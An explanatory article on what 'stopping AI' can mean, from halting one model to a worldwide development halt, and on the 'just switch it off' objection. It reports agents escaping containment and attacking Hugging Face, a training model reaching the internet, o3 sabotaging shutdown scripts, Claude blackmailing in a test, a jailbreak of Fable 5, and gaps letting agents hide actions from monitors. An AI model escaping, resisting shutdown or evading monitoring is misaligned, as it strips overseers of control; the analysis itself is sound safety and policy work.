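# Levels of stopping AI, from one model to worldwide development

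## What can "stopping AI" refer to?

"Stopping AI" can mean anything from withdrawing one faulty product to ending the development of more powerful systems in every country, so two people can disagree about it while picturing different acts. The debate mostly concerns general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which write text and code, operate other software and work through long tasks with little supervision. The most capable models at any moment are called the frontier. Frontier development is work meant to produce general-purpose models more capable than any that exist.

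### How a model comes into being

A model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make whatever led to a good result more likely.

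Both stages use compute, or processing power, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run the trained model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also routinely produces copies of the weights, because many chips hold them at once and the developer saves intermediate versions.

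Loading the weights onto chips and starting the program produces an instance, one running copy of the model. An instance ends when someone stops its process, but the weights stay on the disk, so the same machine can start another instance a moment later. There can be many instances. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 that involved about 1,200 agents. Agents are instances that act through software tools instead of only answering questions.

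Developers usually keep a model's weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them. Several products can also use the same model. According to Perez, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It released Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

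Developers also use their models internally to write code and do research, and some of that research goes into the next model. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. An existing model can also contribute to a new one through distillation, in which a developer trains the new model on the existing model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. The existing model may well belong to a competitor.

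### The five levels

Someone who wants to stop AI can intervene at any point in this process, and at very different scales.

1. A model halt stops the use or the training of one particular model. Anthropic carried one out in June 2026 when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer.
2. A lineage halt stops a model and everything descended from it: its copies, its fine-tuned versions (which someone has trained further for a particular purpose), models trained on its outputs, and successors built from it. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has learned to cheat on safety tests. It withdraws the model, the cheaper one it distilled from it, and the unreleased successor for which the model wrote training data.
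3. In a developer halt, one company stops all or part of its frontier training programme. Anthropic's decision to put off its next pretraining run until at least January 2027, which Lotz reports, is a partial halt of this kind.
4. In an industry halt, every frontier developer under one government stops, by agreement or by law. A US statute forbidding all training runs above a certain number of FLOP would be an example.
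5. In a worldwide halt, frontier development stops in every country able to do it. Barnett thinks such a halt could plausibly grow out of an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies.

The objection that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off also assumes one of these levels, usually without naming it.

### Three questions and five threats

The same questions apply at every level: who must act, which threats end, and which persist?

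It can be unclear who must act, because the party that orders a stop may not be the one that carries it out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut out everyone. In July, agents from the OpenAI test escaped onto the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's defenders ended the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez concludes from such cases that a stop at one point may leave the activity running somewhere else. An account of any halt therefore has to cover what continues as well as what ends.

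Five threats recur in the debate. The most immediate is a misbehaving model that is already running, as in the Hugging Face attack. Another is copies of a model that are outside the developer's control, either because someone stole them or because the developer published them. Deleting the original does not remove these copies, and even a developer that has deleted every copy cannot prove it to others. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

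When people misuse a model, it may still be working exactly as its maker intended. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives novel biological weapons and large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as examples of misuse.

Unsafe training can do harm before a lab releases the model. Lotz writes that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

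The last threat, a race towards systems beyond human control, does not come from any single model. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each party would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the article, compared the expected surge in capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for the laboratories to coordinate. Barnett and colleagues list two further risks, war between states and an extreme concentration of power. Both are closely tied to the race, because an arms race could set off a war and whoever came out far ahead could hold that power.

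A running model, loose copies and misuse all involve models that exist today, while unsafe training and the race between developers involve models that haven't been built yet. A halt that works well for one group of problems may not help with the other.

### Use or development, pause or stop, ability or action

Halting use and halting development can each happen without the other. The June withdrawal ended customers' use of one model and left Anthropic free to train the next. Under the halt that Barnett outlines, governments would forbid training runs above a compute threshold, but people could keep using existing models as long as none of those was catastrophically dangerous. So a worldwide halt to development, the widest of the five levels, would not necessarily shut down any running instances. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a developer with billions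 of dollars coming in would keep that revenue during a pause.

Based on the hardware figures, Barnett considers AI development much easier to restrain than use. An authority that wants to prevent training has to watch a limited number of very large clusters, while one that wants to prevent the use of a dangerous model has to find every small cluster able to run it. This difference reflects how developers build models now, and Barnett allows that later methods could make it less clear.

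Both the use and the development of AI can be stopped in part. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists increasingly strict measures against use: slowing the rate at which customers can send requests, suspending one customer, retiring one version of a model, and closing the whole platform. For development, Barnett and colleagues treat post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, as something authorities might restrict separately from training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that progress depends on algorithms and data as well as compute, so a durable halt would have to cover all three. Otherwise, better algorithms would gradually undo a limit on chips.

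Stopping AI can also be temporary or permanent. A pause may last until a set date, like Anthropic's delay, or until a condition is met. The international halts that Scher discusses would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take a few years or might never happen. *A Narrow Path*, a plan summarised by Barnett and colleagues, sets a period of two decades. Any pause also needs a rule for ending it. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in stages, after training a filter that blocked the known way around its safeguards. Perez finds that existing legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how a stop should end.

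Slowing down is a third option, and here the terms become ambiguous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but also announces the delay to Anthropic's own pretraining. The two statements are compatible because the first is about AI development in general and the second is about a delay of weeks at one company. Whether Amodei supports or opposes a pause therefore depends on which level is meant.

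Last, having the ability to halt AI development differs from using it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that, by Perez's account, asked for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research, not for an immediate halt. Anthropic had argued in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*. Barnett similarly argues that governments should track AI chips and keep chip production concentrated now, so that they can restrain development later if they decide it is necessary. Barnett and colleagues argue that the equipment for doing this has to exist before anyone needs it, since some of it lacks even a working prototype.

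Someone can therefore support building the ability to halt AI development while opposing its use today. But Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI. In Barnett's view, the tools for slowing or steering development are also largely the same as those for halting it, so a government that builds them for a modest purpose also gains the means to halt development.

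### Who is at the frontier at the end of 2026

How many parties each level involves depends on who can build frontier models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models.

The top three models have similar scores. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model 65 points on an index that combines nine evaluations, the highest score of 74 models. In mid-November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such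 as chip design, finance and biology.

In China, by contrast, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Some of the models come from unexpected companies. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released one that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of that month it was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

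Estimates of how far Chinese models trail vary a good deal. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a Mozilla report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart from one another.

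Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the best open-weight contender, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader. The open-weight gap had been 3 points on the previous version. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models with downloadable weights were 26 points behind.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the figure that matters for stopping AI is the gap between Chinese and American models after American companies have slowed down. Today's rankings don't measure that gap, because Chinese developers owe part of their capability to American sources, including distillation from US models and smuggled compute, and part to their own chips, talent and data.

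The number of actors each kind of halt would need is fairly clear. Halting one model or one developer can need only one company, unless the weights are already public. An American industry halt would have to bind the three leaders and probably several more companies. For comparison, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms joined the voluntary White House agreement of September 2026, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as present at the meeting. A Chinese industry halt would have to reach dozens of companies. A worldwide halt would need at least the governments in Washington and Beijing, and through them all of these American and Chinese developers.

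## Which level does the "just switch it off" objection assume?

People who warn of an AI catastrophe are likely to hear that someone could just switch the dangerous system off. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a visit to the British Foreign Office where this was one of the officials' main questions. The question was reasonable, because a model can only run on a machine, which needs electricity and has an owner.

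### The objection and its history

Alan Turing raised the idea in May 1951, in a BBC radio talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing said that if machines came to think more intelligently than people, people might be able to keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but humanity would still feel greatly humbled. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expressed a similar but conditional hope, writing that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

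US President Donald Trump is the best-known person to have voiced the objection lately. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quotes Trump's remark that "we 'always have something to stop them'", namely "a little gear" for any robot that people dislike. RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) adds that Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax. According to Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Trump had earlier answered "there should be" when an interviewer asked in April whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch. That remark was weaker, because the objection assumes that a switch already exists.

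Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, holds a more guarded version of the objection. He told an interviewer in December 2024 that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug," and added that people must make sure the AI cannot counteract an attempt to unplug it (Fortune, 2024).

Specialists support the technical part of the objection. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tells Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff switch is probably "technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". The computer security researcher Nicolas Papernot tells RTL Today that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the academic version of the objection, that AI poses no significant existential risk because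 people could shut down malfunctioning agents.

A careful defender could set the argument out like this:

1. The operators of a dangerous system notice the danger in time.
2. They can stop the system.
3. They will stop it.
4. So that system does no further harm.
5. So AI poses no catastrophic risk.

### From one system to every system

If the first three premises are true, and the system has left nothing running elsewhere, then step 4 follows. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. The first four lines concern one system and the people who run it, while the fifth concerns every system that anyone will ever run. To get from one to the other, the defender needs three more premises:

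6. Every dangerous system has an operator able to notice the danger and stop it.
7. Every one of those operators acts in time.
8. Nobody builds a replacement.

Premise 6 fits a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it fits less well once a program has spread. Papernot gives RTL Today the example of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to interrupt every copy at once, device by device. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice for a centralised system under its operator's full control, but much harder for programs with permission to act on other software and machines. Misuse is a different problem, because someone who runs an open-weight model to attack a power grid already knows it is dangerous and doesn't want to stop it.

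Premise 7 depends on incentives. Vermeer thinks operators have reasons not to use a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. Dahlgren's *Just switch it off* lists some of these reasons: less profit, bad publicity, market share lost to competitors, and a government's fear of falling behind in an arms race. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall that people may also have to decide before they have all the information.

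Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. According to the headline, the reason was that superintelligences built in the United States would overrun the country anyway. This is an argument against the idea that a country can remove the danger by stopping its own systems, but not against switching off one faulty chatbot.

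The objection assumes a model halt, the narrowest of the five levels. Dahlgren makes this explicit by defining "switching off" as deleting a model's weights. People who raise the objection often picture even less, since pulling a plug ends only some of a model's instances. But the conclusion requires either a worldwide halt or a model halt every time anyone runs a dangerous model.

The same gap appears in legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that Hall describes, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. That would make premise 2 more secure for the developers it covers. But the bill would not make anyone use that ability, nor would it stop a developer elsewhere from building something similar.

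### Russell's coffee machine

People who worry about AI usually answer the objection without addressing this gap. The best-known answer is from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in a passage quoted in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Suppose a machine's objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch becomes a subgoal. Russell writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same holds for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. The machine needs only a goal, some understanding of its situation, and a means of interfering with the switch, so this can happen without any fear of death or ill will.

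Burden traces the reasoning to Steve Omohundro, who argued that systems with almost any goal would develop self-preservation, and to Nick Bostrom, who called the general pattern instrumental convergence. Nate Soares and colleagues showed why it is hard to solve the problem by choosing how much the system values being switched off. If the value is too low, the system resists shutdown. If it is too high, the system has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If the system values shutdown and continued operation exactly equally, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent.

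*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) offers a more hopeful analysis, using a model of one human and one robot. The robot moves first and can carry out its plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the plan being worth 10 to the human and 0.3 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

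More generally, if U is the plan's value to the human, waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is at least as large as both the expected value of U and 0. The advantage comes from the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. A robot that was certain its plan was worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting, and would expect to do worse if the human might press the switch by mistake.

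Thorstad thinks the argument that an AI system would resist shutdown is weaker than its supporters suppose. Self-preservation may help a system achieve one goal, but it can have many, including respect for people's wishes and welfare. Predicting that it would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe means assuming that it gives those other goals little or no weight.

Thorstad makes a related point about a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to stop its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies that a human's request can change what the agent prefers. A dog that prefers to eat what it has found on the pavement may prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying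 on would turn out badly. Thorstad allows that a system indifferent to human preferences would not respond this way, but asks for an argument that developers will build one. Experiments on current models have found some resistance to shutdown, much of which disappeared when researchers gave clearer instructions.

This dispute matters a great deal for premise 2, but both sides are discussing whether people can stop a particular system once they try. Suppose engineers solved that problem, and every model came with a switch that it could not disable and had no incentive to disable. Someone in every company and country that ran such a model would still have to notice the danger and press the switch, and competitors could still train another. Even if Russell lost the argument about the coffee machine, the defender would not have established step 5. Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise. The paper concludes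 that arguments for existential risk need further assumptions and evidence, not that the risk is absent.

Conitzer notes that even if an AI is willing to accept shutdown, people must still judge correctly when to shut it down and then act on that judgment. To reduce the need for both, Conitzer proposes that developers give the AI the primary goal of being switched off and place the off button where only a dangerously capable system could reach it. Such a system would then shut itself down before anyone had noticed a problem. Conitzer asks whether the developers would study the event or simply restart the system with the button further out of reach, in effect replacing the one that had shut down, and whether competition would push them to repeat this at ever higher levels of capability.

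### Obstacles that have nothing to do with motives

A system can be hard to switch off even if it has no reason to resist. *Can't we just unplug it?* sets motives aside and lists six properties that make switching a system off difficult: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism.

The first two mainly threaten premise 1. A system may gain power or do harm faster than people can react, even if they have full access to the switch. People may also fail to notice how powerful it has become, or notice its power but not that it is heading toward harm. The second mistake is hard to rule out with present methods for examining a model's internal workings.

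Software engineers make systems robust by trying to avoid any single point of failure and planning for someone to pull the power supply from one of their machines. The more robust a system is, the more places someone trying to stop it has to find and shut down. Expansionism, the post's word for replication and growth, adds new places during the search. Defence covers anything that could deter or defeat a shutdown attempt, including weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection.

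Once hospitals, businesses and public offices rely on an AI system, switching it off harms them too, so they will object and the shutdown may not happen. According to Papernot in RTL Today, this dependence makes it harder to use computing power as a kill switch, because legitimate functions would stop along with the dangerous one. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an AI built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system, where a shutdown might disrupt civilisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) expects some AIs to gain users, or even fans, who actively resist a shutdown, and compares the difficulty to permanently closing Bitcoin or every illegal website.

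The unplugging post predicted that dependence would cause trouble first, and that emotional attachment to AI companions may matter as much as economic need. Dependence is also the property that most clearly carries over from stopping one system to stopping all of them. A country that switched off one model might move its hospitals to a competitor's, but if it had to switch off every capable model at once, the hospitals would have no replacement.

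### Twenty decisions

Premise 7 is harder to satisfy than it seems. Suppose twenty separate decisions to stop a dangerous model arise over time in different companies and countries, and each has a 0.95 probability of succeeding. If the decisions are independent, the probability that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 0.95. For twenty independent decisions to have a 0.95 probability of all succeeding, each would need a success rate of about 0.9974, or roughly one failure in 390.

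This illustrative example assumes exactly twenty equally difficult decisions, and that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Real decisions would probably be partly linked. Operators may share monitoring tools, and a flaw in those tools would affect all of them, but they also work under different laws and commercial pressures. The average number of failures is one whether the decisions are independent or perfectly linked. Usually no more than two independent decisions fail, but perfectly linked decisions have a one in twenty chance of all failing together and otherwise all succeed.

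Independence has the opposite effect when a single success is enough. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive AI: scientific barriers keep it from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. Any one of these would be enough, so it helps if their weaknesses are unrelated. But the last, which the paper calls oversight, requires people to succeed every time.

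Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can be reliable enough, because more powerful systems need more reliable safety mechanisms and people can only make them so reliable. They also consider the next few thousand years, over which twenty decisions would be remarkably few. The "just switch it off" objection conflates oversight and a ban, which their scheme treats as separate routes to survival with separate difficulties.

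### Two rejoinders

A defender of the objection can fairly complain that the example treats every failure as final. Operators who fail to stop a system on Monday can try again on Tuesday. If a second attempt also has a 0.95 chance of success, independent of the first, each decision succeeds with a probability of 0.9975, and the chance of getting through all twenty rises from 0.36 to about 0.95. Events in 2026 give this some support. Hugging Face's defenders stopped the July attack, and Vermeer tells Hall that local measures could be enough for the kind of incident seen so far.

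This rejoinder depends on people getting a second attempt. A fraud or a network intrusion usually leaves people able to respond. A system that has spread to unknown machines, or helped someone release a pathogen, may not, and Conitzer warns that by the time people recognise a dangerous level of capability, it may be too late to stop the system from preventing its own shutdown. Repetition also helps less if the first attempt failed because the operator didn't want to lose money, since the operator will probably feel the same way the next time. So the rejoinder works well for harms people can recover from, but the objection was supposed to rule out catastrophes, many of which are catastrophes because people can't recover from them. The defender may reply that nobody has shown such failures to be likely. That is a reasonable challenge to someone predicting disaster, but it doesn't prove that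 there is no risk.

The other reply is that humanity could stop everyone. If the danger became obvious, governments could close the data centres, arrest anyone who carried on, and sort out the consequences later. This is physically possible, and it would supply all the missing premises at once.

But "we can switch it off" has changed from a statement about an operator and a machine into a prediction that governments with competing interests will agree on the danger, accept the losses, and enforce the decision on one another. *Can't we just unplug it?* raises the question of who "we" are and how "we" would agree to unplug something. Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research tells RTL Today that no single person controls AI as a whole, although whoever controls the machines behind one system can shut that system down. Vermeer considers a local switch trivial but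 calls doing the same thing globally "an almost impossible thing to do".

Cappelen and colleagues describe the political difficulty as a race that no single player can stop, because a ban needs worldwide agreement and every participant has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. They don't conclude that a ban is impossible, and they suggest that AI accidents might create support for one. A defender who relies on this rejoinder therefore agrees with campaigners for a worldwide halt that humanity's safety may depend on being able to stop everyone. The campaigners add that somebody has to build that ability beforehand.

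### The opposite slip, and two kinds of off switch

People also make the opposite mistake, inferring "nobody can stop AI" from "one system may resist". Williams (2025), in *If AI attempts to take over world*, begins with a test in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown, then declares AI "already beyond the point" of a physical kill switch. But according to Thorstad, both the supervisor Claude threatened and the emails revealing the supervisor's affair were fictional. The test is evidence about how a model may behave when it has the opportunity, which is a good reason to doubt premise 2, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was unable to stop Claude.

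Williams also mentions AI's sprawling data centres. These are a better reason to doubt that a single switch could turn off all AI, but they give no reason to think people couldn't shut down each data centre. Even *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which describes how a superintelligent system might hide or copy itself, allows that people may be able to disable it.

Confusing the levels is a worse mistake when the conclusion is about AI development. A halt to training prevents the next model from being created, so that model can't resist. Competition between companies and states may cause such a halt to fail, but whether Claude would blackmail a supervisor has almost no bearing on it.

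Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "off switch", which can mean two very different things. One is a control on a particular system, such as Russell's off-switch or Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by the software company MuleSoft. Scribner reports that Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account.

"Off-switch" can also mean an international capacity to halt AI development. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* grants that people can deactivate individual AIs, but notes that AI development has no off-switch and therefore proposes an international one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, also uses the term in this sense. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. A better button on each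 machine would not address that fear, because they think the danger comes from building such a system at all.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "branding is hard" and that "building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. MIRI wants governments to have the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits on the development, deployment and spread of very powerful general systems, if they ever decide to. Bourgon distinguished these systems from current applications of AI and said that the political will for such limits does not yet exist. MIRI has drafted a model international agreement that lists the parts such a capability would need.

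Even sympathetic readers can miss the distinction between shutting down running systems and halting development. In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) aims to expand on MIRI's idea and proposes mechanical circuit breakers, unconnected to the internet, that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut the internet's power. That might stop many running systems, but it would not commit any government to halting development once the power returned.

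## What does it take to halt one model?

To halt a model, someone has to notice a problem, someone with authority has to decide that it is serious enough to act on, and someone has to switch off the machines running it. Every company that sells access to the model then has to withdraw it, and the model has to stay off while customers ask for it back. Different people control these steps, and each can fail in a different way.

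| Step | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer's monitoring staff, or outsiders such as researchers and victims | Monitoring misses the behaviour, or nobody knows whose model it is |
| Decide to stop | The developer, or a government | People wait for certainty, or disagree about the danger |
| Stop the running instances | Whoever operates the machines | The shutdown mechanism breaks, or some instances run elsewhere |
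| Withdraw access | The developer, cloud companies and firms that build products on the model | Someone overlooks a route to the model |
| Keep the model off | The developer, or a government if the law forbids a restart | Customers, investors or competitors make the halt too costly |

A developer controls nearly everything about a model still in training, because the model has no customers yet, but halting a released model involves many more parties. OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 without needing anyone else's help, whereas the suspension of two Anthropic models in June involved the US government, three cloud companies and many customers.

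### Noticing and deciding

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and for twelve days the people who could have switched them off did not know that they needed to. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

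In August OpenAI adopted a rule that limits how long staff may take to decide whether to pause a model's activity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring behind the rule. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces in one step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

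The August rule reverses the usual burden of proof by having staff pause a run when they are uncertain. Staff who have to prove danger before stopping a run will often let it continue, because half an hour is rarely enough to prove anything about a complicated system and idle chips cost money. As an invented example, suppose a pause costs $1 million and an unstopped breach costs $50 million. Pausing is then cheaper whenever the alert has more than a 2 per cent chance of being real, and few investigators could rule that out in 30 minutes.

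The monitoring is compulsory for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol uses tools. It also covers all other tool use by Astra, a stronger model that may be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the monitored models use. That is a considerable amount for a company short of chips, and the monitoring covers only the first two steps of a halt.

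The rule also has two gaps. The clock starts only when the monitoring system detects something, so behaviour that it misses can continue indefinitely. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The second gap is that requiring staff to pause a run is of little use if the mechanism for pausing it doesn't work.

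### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, a month after the rule was introduced, an internal OpenAI research model reached the internet from a closed environment. Detection was far quicker than in July. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

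The incident therefore lasted up to about 2 hours and 50 minutes, and somebody at OpenAI knew about the alert for roughly nine-tenths of that time. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, as its scope suggests, staff should have dismissed the alert or paused the run within about 45 minutes of the start. The run stopped about two hours later than that.

Such a delay can happen even when the model isn't trying to cause one. Someone who acknowledges an alert may assume that the automatic system has already acted. Whoever discovers that it hasn't may then need to find a colleague with the authority and access to end an expensive run. An automatic shutdown that staff trust but that doesn't work can be worse than none, because without one they would go straight to the manual control. Developers could reduce this risk by rehearsing shutdowns on real runs and by giving the person who receives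 the alert the power to stop the run.

Detection may also have been less reliable than the 15-minute figure suggests. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a later review found other attempts to reach the internet that the monitoring system had missed. Forkast appears to use AI to write its articles, so this claim deserves some caution, but a system can catch one attempt quickly and still miss others.

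In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing the August safeguards, and concludes that those safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October and decided to train a fresh model instead of continuing with this one.

### Shutdown experiments

The September failure was a fault in OpenAI's equipment, and neither TechSpot nor Kahn reports that the model tampered with the shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had tested in 2025 whether models would do so if they could. Its paper *Shutdown resistance* describes experiments in which a model worked through simple maths problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It could allow this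 or disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when explicitly instructed to allow it.

Critics, including researchers at Google DeepMind, objected that the models had received conflicting instructions. They were told both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, so a model that disabled the script might simply have misjudged which instruction took priority. Palisade Research tried several wordings, including one that told the models to put allowing the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but Palisade found that OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the script.

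Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the result, but not all of it. The behaviour fits Russell's argument that a machine with a task has a reason to stay on. But o3 could succeed only because the researchers had put the off-switch on the same computer and let the model edit it. An operator can keep the switch on a separate system that the model has no permission to change. The experiments are thus a useful warning about how to build a shutdown mechanism, but weaker evidence that a company could not stop a model on its own servers. They also involved models that developers have long since replaced.

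### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, using prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model in any country. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said all its other models would remain available.

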